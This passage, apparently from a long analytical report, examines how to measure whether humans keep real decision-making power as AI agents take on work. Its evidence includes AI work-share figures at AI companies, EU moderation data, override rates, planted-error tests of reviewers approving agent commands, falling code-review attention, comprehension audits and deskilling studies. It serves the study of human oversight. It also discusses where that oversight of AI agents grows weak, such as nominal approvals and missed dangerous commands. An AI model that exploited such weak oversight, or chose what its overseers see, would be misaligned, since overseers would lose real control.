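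Other 2026 figures from the same company vary with the unit measured. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. For code, Anthropic puts Claude's share at 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

| What the fraction counts | AI's share at Anthropic |
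|---|---|
| Hours worked by employees and interactive agents | 86% |
| Code written | 80% |
| Research and development work that AI led | 26% |

Any of these measures could appear in a headline. The first two measure activity and output, so the objection to adoption figures applies fully to them. Only the third comes close to measuring decisions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures how often the company's agents finish a delegated research task without help. The Rundown AI gives estimated success rates that rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

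These are success rates on delegated tasks, not shares of all work. If a researcher delegates 10 of her 100 tasks at a 46% success rate, agents finish about 5% of her work unaided. If she delegates 60, they finish about 28%. Growth in delegation could therefore matter more than growth in the success rate, which doesn't measure how much people delegate.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If they sent four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 68%, even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so some of the reported improvement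 may come from people getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate, a decision they still seem to be making themselves.

In a September report from OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). An intervention is a moment when a person changed what was happening, so the number of interventions is a closer measure of human decisions than the number of finished tasks. However, that number could fall because the agents get better or because people stop checking on them, and the drop would look the same in both cases.

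OpenAI also said in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. By November there were signs that AI was contributing more to the ideas. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, The Rundown AI reports. They also criticized the agents' research judgment. These are a few people's recollections about two models, so they can't establish a trend. But they concern planning, and a company would learn more about human agency by counting how many of its main research directions came from people than by counting lines of code.

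Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reported that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This supports the claim that AI does a lot of the work, but doesn't show what share of the decisions it makes.

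### Content moderation in the European Union

The largest public record of automated decisions is the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which covers social media, online shops and similar services. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires these platforms to give users reasons when they restrict content, for example by removing a post or hiding a product listing. Platforms also send each statement of reasons to the database and report how far they automated the decision.

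In early September 2026, the database showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million restrictions a day. The platforms described 43% of the decisions, about 9 million a day, as fully automated.

This decision-share indicator is useful because it covers a legally defined kind of decision, updates almost continuously, and uses data anyone can download. People also care about these decisions, which affect what they can say and sell. But the remaining 57% is not the human share, because it includes decisions that platforms partly automated. Spending ten seconds of human attention on each of those 2.2 billion statements would take about 6,000 people working full time, and spending a minute on each would take about 35,000. The percentage doesn't show whether people spent either amount of time or much less.

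The denominator also isn't a count of all decisions, because the statements cover only restrictions. A moderator who reads 100 posts and removes 3 has made 100 decisions but produces 3 statements. If software scans the same posts and leaves nearly all of them up, those decisions are missing as well. But one person's decision to ban a shop with 5,000 listings might produce 5,000 statements.

Full automation doesn't necessarily involve modern AI. A filter that blocks a fixed list of words is fully automated, but the person who wrote the list decided what it would block. The percentage of fully automated decisions could rise because a platform replaced its moderators with a model that nobody there understands, or because it lengthened its list of banned words. The rise is evidence about human agency mainly in the first case.

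### How a total can move in the wrong direction

The 43% figure pools 367 platforms of very different sizes, and pooled percentages can mislead. Suppose there are only two platforms, A and B, and each makes 500 moderation decisions. A automates 30% and B automates 90%. Then A grows to 4,500 decisions, and both platforms automate a slightly larger share of their decisions.

| | Decisions before | Automated before | Decisions after | Automated after |
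|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 500 | 30% | 4,500 | 35% |
| Platform B | 500 | 90% | 500 | 95% |
| Total | 1,000 | 60% | 5,000 | 41% |

The automated share of decisions has risen by five points on each platform but fallen by nineteen points overall, because platform A, which relies more on people, now makes nine tenths of the decisions instead of half. Anyone watching only the overall share would wrongly conclude that humans were taking decisions back.

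Keeping A and B at their original weights of one half each corrects the figure. The automated share then rises from 60% to 65%, which matches what happened on each platform. The other 24 points come from A's growth. Statisticians call the general pattern Simpson's paradox, and the correction resembles a consumer price index, which tracks a fixed basket of goods so that changes in what people buy aren't mistaken for changes in prices.

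The same error can also cause a false alarm. If B grows to 4,500 decisions while A stays at 500, and both platforms automate five percentage points less than before, the total automated share still rises from 60% to 79%. A regulator with a warning level of 70% would raise an alarm even though each platform was leaving a larger share of its decisions to people, as she wanted.

A change in the European figure doesn't mean much until it is split by platform and preferably by type of violation, since counterfeit handbags and political speech require different amounts of judgment. The database makes this possible because every statement can be downloaded, whereas most other figures on automated decisions come as a single percentage.

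### Decisions by public authorities

Governments automated many decisions long before current AI, so public administration is a useful place to see what a falling human share of decisions can and can't show. When a tax office computes a bill from wages that employers have already reported, no official needs to look at it. But officials had little to decide about such bills before automation either, and the same is true of permits that follow a fixed formula.

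An agency's count therefore needs to separate decisions that the law fixes from decisions that call for discretion, such as whether an applicant is fit to drive. Suppose an agency makes 900,000 fixed decisions and 100,000 discretionary ones each year. Software already makes half of the fixed decisions and people make all the others, so the human share is 55%. If the agency automates the remaining fixed decisions, the human share falls to 10%, although no official has lost any discretion. If it instead automates all the discretionary decisions, which is the change that ought to worry people, the share falls only to 45%.

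Legal definitions can hide automation completely. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. This is sensible because it gives every decision an accountable owner and lets people appeal. But a statistician who used the Act's definition would count all of these decisions as made by a human. A usable series for any country would have to state whether it counts the legal decision-maker or the person or program that worked out the result.

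### Replacement or growth

The human share of decisions can fall because machines take over decisions that people used to make, or because machines make decisions that nobody made before. For example, a newspaper editor chooses one front page for all her readers, while a social media feed chooses a different page for each user, many times a day. If both kinds of choice count, the human share falls from all of them to almost none, even though the editor still chooses her front page as she did before.

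Two hypothetical hospitals show the difference. At each, doctors start out making 1,000 treatment decisions a month. One hospital adds a system that watches patients overnight and makes 9,000 small adjustments a month to monitors and pumps. Nobody made these adjustments before. The other hospital hands 900 of its doctors' treatment decisions to a system.

| | Human decisions | Machine decisions | Human share | Human share of the original 1,000 |
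|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 100% |
| Second hospital | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10% |

The last column distinguishes them by applying the fixed basket from the two platforms to kinds of decision. It takes the consequential kinds of decision that people made in a base year and shows who makes those same decisions each year.

Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers gives some evidence of how much AI-assisted work is new. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they used Claude in 60% of their work, and 27% of the Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. About 16 of every 100 units of work were therefore new, and excluding them lowers the share involving Claude from 60% to about 52%. So growth explains part of the 60% figure, but far from most of it. These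 are self-reports from more than a year ago, about much weaker models, and using Claude for a task is very different from letting it decide. The same question would be worth asking again now about decisions.

For agents running in parallel, growth in total work probably explains much more of the fall in the human share. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per person per day in October 2026, an elevenfold increase. Nobody did most of that work before, because there were never six times as many researchers to do it. The human share of hours has therefore fallen sharply without a matching loss of decisions that humans used to make.

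New decisions can still be harmful. Australia's robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, compared welfare recipients' reported fortnightly earnings with an average of their yearly income from tax records, and automatically raised debts where the two didn't match. Officials had checked such mismatches before, but in far smaller numbers, so most of these were decisions that nobody would otherwise have made. Many people received demands for money they didn't owe and had to find years-old payslips to prove it. The government eventually conceded that debts based on averaging alone had no legal basis. A fixed basket of decisions would have missed most of this, because officials went on making roughly the decisions they had made before. But humans designed the scheme, kept it running despite complaints and finally ended it, so it was arguably a case of some people using machines badly against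 others rather than of humans losing control to machines.

A fall in the overall human share is weak evidence of a loss of agency, because on present figures growth in the total number of decisions explains it at least as well. A fall within a fixed basket of decisions is much stronger evidence, especially if it extends to planning decisions and the rules that govern individual cases. Someone would still need to check whether people chose to delegate these decisions and can stop doing so. The basket also needs regular updating, because a list from 2020 would omit choices that matter a great deal now, such as what an AI agent may do without asking.

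Growth alone can lower the human share of decisions, because human attention is limited. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the process instead of each result. If a person can properly consider 100 items a day, the human share is 100% when 100 items arrive and 10% when 1,000 do. The lower share may be fine if she picks the 100 items that matter most. But if an AI system picks them, it has agenda control, and she will still be counted as making 100 decisions a day.

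## Whether human approval is real

Approval is nominal when it would almost never change the outcome, so a person who approves 100 machine decisions a day may be deciding all of them or none. Organizations have a reason to collect even nominal approvals, because European data protection law restricts decisions that machines make alone, and adding a person to the process can take a company outside the restriction. Regulators foresaw this. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their guidance, which requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but they have not yet fully defined "meaningful".

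Four measures can help show whether human approval is real: how often reviewers override the system, how long they take, whether they catch planted errors, and whether they can explain what they approved.

### Why people sign without deciding

Automation bias means accepting a system's output without checking it. The habit is understandable, because someone who has checked 200 recommendations and found them all correct will expect the next one to be correct too, and will usually be right.

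*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over her own conduct (which exhaustion can weaken, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. If she lacks any of these, her approval probably means little.

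Even reviewers who start out diligent can lose motivation. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline answers or on mistakes they had learned to expect from the AI. So a reviewer who skips most items isn't necessarily rubber-stamping if she chooses sensibly which to skip.

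In an older case, at Polish job centers, the reviewers mainly lacked power. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. About a third were placed in the profile with the fewest options. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the designers meant the tool to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. Many clerks instead treated the computer as the decision-maker, and the rules made a profile difficult to change.

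Trust in the tool can't fully explain this. In an official evaluation, 44% of job center staff called it useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) found that policy, organization, professional norms and technology all shaped how far caseworkers could oversee the same tool. Training caseworkers to be more skeptical would not have changed the rules they worked under.

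Some clerks used their own judgment and adjusted profiles to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks also entered the interview answers, so they could perhaps change a profile by choosing different answers, without an override appearing in the records. People higher up also kept control. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling law in 2018, and the government dropped the system a year later.

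### What an override rate can hide

The override rate is the share of system recommendations that the human reviewer changes or rejects. Organizations can often calculate it from logs they already keep. Unfortunately, it mixes two things that matter separately. Leaving aside needless overrides,

override rate = system's error rate × reviewer's detection rate

A 2% override rate could mean that the system is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches every error, or that the system is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer catches one error in ten.

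| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 2% | 20% |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 10% |
| Overrides per 1,000 cases | 20 | 20 |
| Errors let through per 1,000 cases | 0 | 180 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 50 | about 5 |

Two reviewers can each reject 2% of a system's decisions even if one catches every error and the other catches only 10%. Planting 50 known errors among the ordinary cases distinguishes them, because the inattentive reviewer would catch about 5 and rarely more than 10. The result also gives an estimate of the system's error rate, since a reviewer who rejects 2% of ordinary cases but detects only 10% of errors implies an error rate of about 20%. A perfect score doesn't quite prove that a reviewer catches every error, because someone who misses one error in twenty would still catch all 50 about 8% of the time.

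Real reviewers also reject correct recommendations. A reviewer who rejected one case in fifty at random, without reading any, would have a 2% override rate whatever the system's error rate. A fair test therefore has to include cases known to be correct. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

High override rates are easier to interpret than low ones, because a person who often changes the outcome can't be giving only nominal approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to run a command. Users evidently exercise judgment over plans. The 3% could reflect careless clicking, as Anthropic suspects, or it could be about right, since most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

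### Time per review

Review time can settle some cases that an override rate leaves open, because nobody can consider a file in less time than it takes to read. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum applied this measure to Cigna, a large American health insurer. Company records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests and procedures that weren't on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

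One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, but those two months contain only 1,416.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. Two members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California over the practice, The Hospitalist reports.

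If the records are right, the doctors' approval was nominal. People at Cigna, not a machine, still held the decision role, because they wrote and controlled the list and knew what it did. In 2014 they considered adding a nerve test to it, estimated that this would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and went ahead. An indicator based on review times would have correctly shown that the doctors weren't deciding, but would have given a false alarm about human agency at the company as a whole.

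Review time is also much better evidence of empty approval than of real approval. A reviewer can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a file that stays open for ten minutes may have been on her screen while she took a phone call. Average times are even less informative, because a reviewer who clears 95 simple cases in 2 seconds each and spends 10 minutes on each of 5 hard ones averages about 32 seconds per case, the same as one who spends 32 seconds on every case regardless of difficulty. Comparing the full spread of times with the difficulty of the cases gives much better evidence of whether anyone is exercising judgment.

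### Planted errors

Anthropic ran a planted-error test before it changed how Claude Code asks for permission. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Either automation bias or fatigue would produce this pattern.

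The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and published the result to explain why an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most of these requests. Even if developers in real work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

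The override formula works only if the rejection rate and the detection rate come from the same reviewers and concern the same kind of error. Here, dividing the 3% rejection rate by the 13.6% detection rate would imply that 22% of all the agent's commands deserve rejection, which is hard to believe if most are routine. This is probably because users reject commands for reasons other than danger, such as a change of mind, and because paid testers behave differently from users.

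Tests that use planted errors can miss failures that happen after a reviewer notices the error. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that oversight can fail for institutional reasons even when a person could have spotted the problem. Staff may hesitate to act for fear of liability, or the organization may respond too slowly to a correct warning. A test that ends when the reviewer flags the error would count both cases as successes, so it is better to follow the planted case to the end and check whether the outcome changed.

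### Code review in 224 organizations

Few organizations publish the results of such tests, but software projects leave public records of how people review each other's work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) used these records to look for signs of falling attention in 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI in the open. Their unit of analysis was the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that other people can review before it is merged. Between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests were merged per quarter.

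The study compares the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. It counts a pull request as reviewed if at least one human other than the author gave it a formal review within eight weeks. It also measures how many line-specific comments human reviewers left per thousand lines of changed code. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests involved AI, based on traces such as automatic signatures, which many tools don't leave.

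The review rate for pull requests without detected AI use stayed near 80%. The rate for those with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, although the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. Comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, AI-assisted work received 36% as many as all work did in early 2024, and other work received 46% as many.

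This looks like the same number of signatures with less thought behind each one, and it may be. But comments per line can fall without any loss of attention, because the number of lines has grown. The study's totals make it possible to separate the two:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
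| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, far less than the 54% to 64% fall per line. If the extra lines are mostly tests, repetitive code or generated files, which the study doesn't exclude, they may not need many comments. Automated reviewers may also catch small mistakes before a human reviews the code, and people may discuss changes in meetings or in the review's summary text, neither of which counts here. But if the extra lines do need scrutiny, the fall per line is the right figure to worry about.

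The clearest warning comes from 42 accounts that put through 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all accepted pull requests rose from 5% to 15%. Some of the decline in review comes from new projects joining the data. Among projects active throughout, humans reviewed 44% of the accounts' work in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone, so some of the work may not be AI-written.

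None of these figures measures the override rate or reviewers' understanding. A reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say, and about three quarters of the other pull requests had no line comments.

### Asking people what they approved

The most direct way to check whether someone understood what she approved is to ask her about it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also note that research can count as led by Claude in Anthropic's figures even if the human supervising it doesn't understand it.

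One proposal is to conduct comprehension audits of AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. Participants could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. They would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices, but they wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the industry as a whole can't. For each important aspect, at least one person must have understood it when the team approved the work. If nobody did, the company would pause any release that depends on it until the team fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

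The paper gives an invented example of what such questioning could find. A team gives a good account of a system that ranks experiments, and humans have reviewed every pull request at normal speed. The team's leader says that unfinished runs don't enter the ranking, but the code fills in their missing scores, so an unfinished run can win.

Auditors can't question people about everything, so they would take a sample. If a share *p* of contributions would fail an audit and auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

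1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding one, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits.

The formula assumes that auditors recognize every failure they see. If they recognized only 60%, the 99% would drop to 94%, which is still high. A bigger problem is that a single failure is hard to interpret. A company where only 5% of contributions would fail could expect at least one failure in more than half of its quarterly rounds, so an alarm triggered by the first failure would regularly flag fairly careful companies. Bodkin and colleagues treat one failure as a reason for closer scrutiny. The number of failures is more informative, but still imprecise. Finding 4 in 17 suggests a failure rate of about 24%, but anything from 7% to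 50% would be consistent with it.

Comprehension audits have no track record yet. The suggested pilot would run 22 audits over about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. It might improve oversight as well as measure it, because experiments from 1996 found that people who feel accountable for a decision check more and show less automation bias. Passing an audit would not prove that anyone holds a decision role, since a Polish job center clerk might have been able to explain the profiling system perfectly but unable to change any of its results.

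### Supervising by interruption

Some people no longer approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how often Claude Code users let the agent run with every action approved automatically. According to The Decoder, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. This difference does not necessarily mean that experienced users are giving up control.

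Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by stepping in when it goes wrong instead of approving every step. They interrupt it in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. This fits Anthropic's interpretation because someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt.

That seems plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users who had always wanted to give the agent more independence and eventually changed the settings. People who disliked working this way may also have quit long before their 750th session. And an interruption doesn't show that the user was following the work, since she may have noticed only that the result looked wrong. Anthropic also found that, in the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping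 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months, which gave users more to follow. Planting errors in the middle of runs would show whether experienced users catch as much by interrupting as new users do through manual approval.

The automatic approval rate is already becoming less useful as an indicator. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Any later rise will partly reflect the new default, so later rates aren't directly comparable with the February figures. Users probably lost little real control through the change, because the testers had caught few dangerous commands by hand. A fall in the share of plans that users reject, measured at 39%, would be more worrying, although researchers would again need to plant errors to find out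 whether the plans had improved or people had stopped reading them.

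## Whether delegated decisions can be taken back

Reversibility is the ability to return a delegated decision to humans without unacceptable expense or disruption. An agency that automates all its rulings can still be in charge of them if its staff could take the work back when they disliked the results. The human share of decisions and the override rate measure what people do now, so they don't show whether people could take decisions back.

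### Why the ability matters even if nobody uses it

Whether people keep their agency when they delegate decisions seems to depend on whether they can revoke the delegation, even if every decision today would be the same either way. The argument for this has four premises.

1. Agency depends on what people could do, as well as on what they do. A shopkeeper who has left her taxes to the same accountant for twenty years still controls them, because she could dismiss him tomorrow.

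2. Identical decisions can conceal different abilities. Two pension offices may run the same software on the same claims, while only one of them still employs anybody who could assess a claim without it.

3. If people can revoke a delegation, leaving it in place is their decision. This needs a condition, since someone who can't tell that a system has gone wrong will never have a reason to revoke it.

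4. If people can't revoke a delegation, it continues whatever they want. They may like the results, but they would get the same results if they hated them.

With that condition added, the argument seems sound, but few delegations are strictly irrevocable. Taking one back might cause a week of delays or leave pensions unpaid for two years. Loss of agency is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much disruption is too much.

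An airline pilot using autopilot makes few of the steering decisions but can disconnect it in a second. If agency depends on being able to take decisions back, she has kept hers, provided that she can still fly the plane by hand. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected itself. The pilots had control of an aircraft that could still fly, but they stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. The accident shows that a working off switch isn't enough, though one accident doesn't show that pilots in general have lost the skill.

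When the last claims handler retires from an insurer that uses an automated claims system, her departure doesn't change the system's decisions. The directors can still legally switch it off, but then nobody would settle claims. They could probably hire handlers from a competitor, so the insurer has lost less than it seems. If no insurer has handlers left, though, there is nobody to hire. Checking firms one at a time would therefore raise alarms too early, and could miss the point at which the whole industry runs out of skilled people.

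### The objection from electricity

No modern city could give up electricity, and few countries could feed themselves without synthetic fertilizer. People who depend on these technologies still choose their own aims, so a dependence that they can't realistically reverse is not by itself a loss of agency.

Depending on something to carry out a decision differs from depending on it to make the decision. A city that can't do without electricity can still choose between gas and solar power and decide who pays. A city that depends in the same way on an AI system to set its housing policy can choose that policy only if people can overrule the system or replace it with one that follows other priorities.

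This reply narrows the original claim. The insurer could keep its agency without any claims handlers if its directors could change the rules, check that the system follows them, and switch to another system if it doesn't. Checking still takes people who understand claims, though perhaps far fewer. Means and ends are also hard to separate. For example, cities built around cars made some ways of living impractical, though nobody voted against them.

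### What an organization could measure

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations benchmark their ability to restore human decision-making, which would require maintaining expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate. Five measures would cover much of this.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance | Give staff real cases without AI | People may be out of practice and recover within weeks |
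| Number of qualified people | Count those who pass the unaided test | Job titles and licenses can outlast the skill |
| Time to restore manual operation | Switch the system off in a drill | Staff prepare for a drill they know about |
| Cost of switching systems | Move a sample of the work to another supplier | Both suppliers may use the same model |
| Entry-level hiring | Personnel records | Hiring also falls in recessions |

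A count of qualified people means little unless it is compared with the volume of work. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a week and a person can decide 50, so it would need 200 people to decide them all by hand. If only 60 remain, they could take back 30% of the cases. If all 200 remain but cheap automation has raised the volume to 100,000 cases, they could take back only 10%, even though nobody has lost any skill. The 10% figure would be a false alarm if the agency could pick out the cases that matter most, or fall back on a simple rule for the rest.

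Lost skills can also return. The US Navy had largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, but resumed in 2015 because it worried about attacks on satellite navigation. This was possible because books and teachers still existed. A poor result on an unaided test is much less alarming if retraining takes a month than if nobody is left to do the training.

### Do experts lose skills they stop using?

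The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen. The study covered about three months before the introduction and three months after. The centers used the AI only on certain dates, so the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. The share of unaided colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 before the introduction to 22.4% of 648 after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

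The endoscopists may have come to rely on the AI, but the study had no comparison group of centers without it, and the mix of patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more people off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop.

The endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the AI, which is puzzling because their rate without it had been higher a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it through using it. It seems at least as plausible that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain why the later rates were low both with and without the AI.

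A Norwegian trial came closer to testing reversibility because it continued after the endoscopists stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

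| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because when researchers measured the Polish endoscopists' unaided work, the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. If so, the AI changed their habits but left their skills intact, which would suggest that the loss can be reversed. But the trial can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, and several of the less experienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed. Most endoscopists also used the AI for only about 100 examinations, so the trial is weak evidence about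 the effects of ten years of use.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. This is a thin basis for concluding either that AI makes experts worse or that it doesn't.

### Do beginners acquire the skills at all?

Most other experiments concern learning, which affects who could take decisions back in ten years. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. A random half could use an AI assistant able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap the paper gives as 17%, and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code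 needs most. This was probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it do everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have just been more curious.

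Staff who are tested without AI may use it anyway, as participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. In one pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, and in the next, about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), which is close to a replication, supports the same conclusion. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The agent's users produced better first versions but understood their own code much less well. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did slightly better than the other group, but they did worse once the analysis accounted for their better starting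 point.

Results outside programming are more mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later unaided exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that a version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% with no detectable loss on the exam. In an experiment with 354 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI on 15 fraction problems did worse on three more after the AI was removed without warning.

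*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found, by contrast, that undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and the gain was still there a week later. According to Fan, the gain came mostly from students who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

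Fan finds that results across this literature depend on how much of the thinking people still do themselves, although no experiment has assigned that at random. Fan also points out that AI companies' usage logs cover millions of conversations but don't record what anyone can do without the tool. The experiments also don't settle whether a loss lasts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that poor scores soon after AI use don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss. Judging reversibility requires knowing how long people take to catch up once they start practicing again, and that figure is missing.

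### Where future experts come from

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, February 2026), three economists argue that automating junior work shrinks the supply of people who can check what AI produces. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most cognitive work. They call the problem the Missing Junior Loop. Law firms, for example, have long had juniors review contracts, both because the contracts need reviewing and because the work trains juniors to become partners who can spot a bad one. Once AI reviews contracts more cheaply, each firm saves money by hiring fewer juniors, but years later there are fewer partners who can spot a bad contract.

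Their model treats expertise as a stock, *S*, that practice fills and time drains. In simpler notation, its yearly change is

δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S

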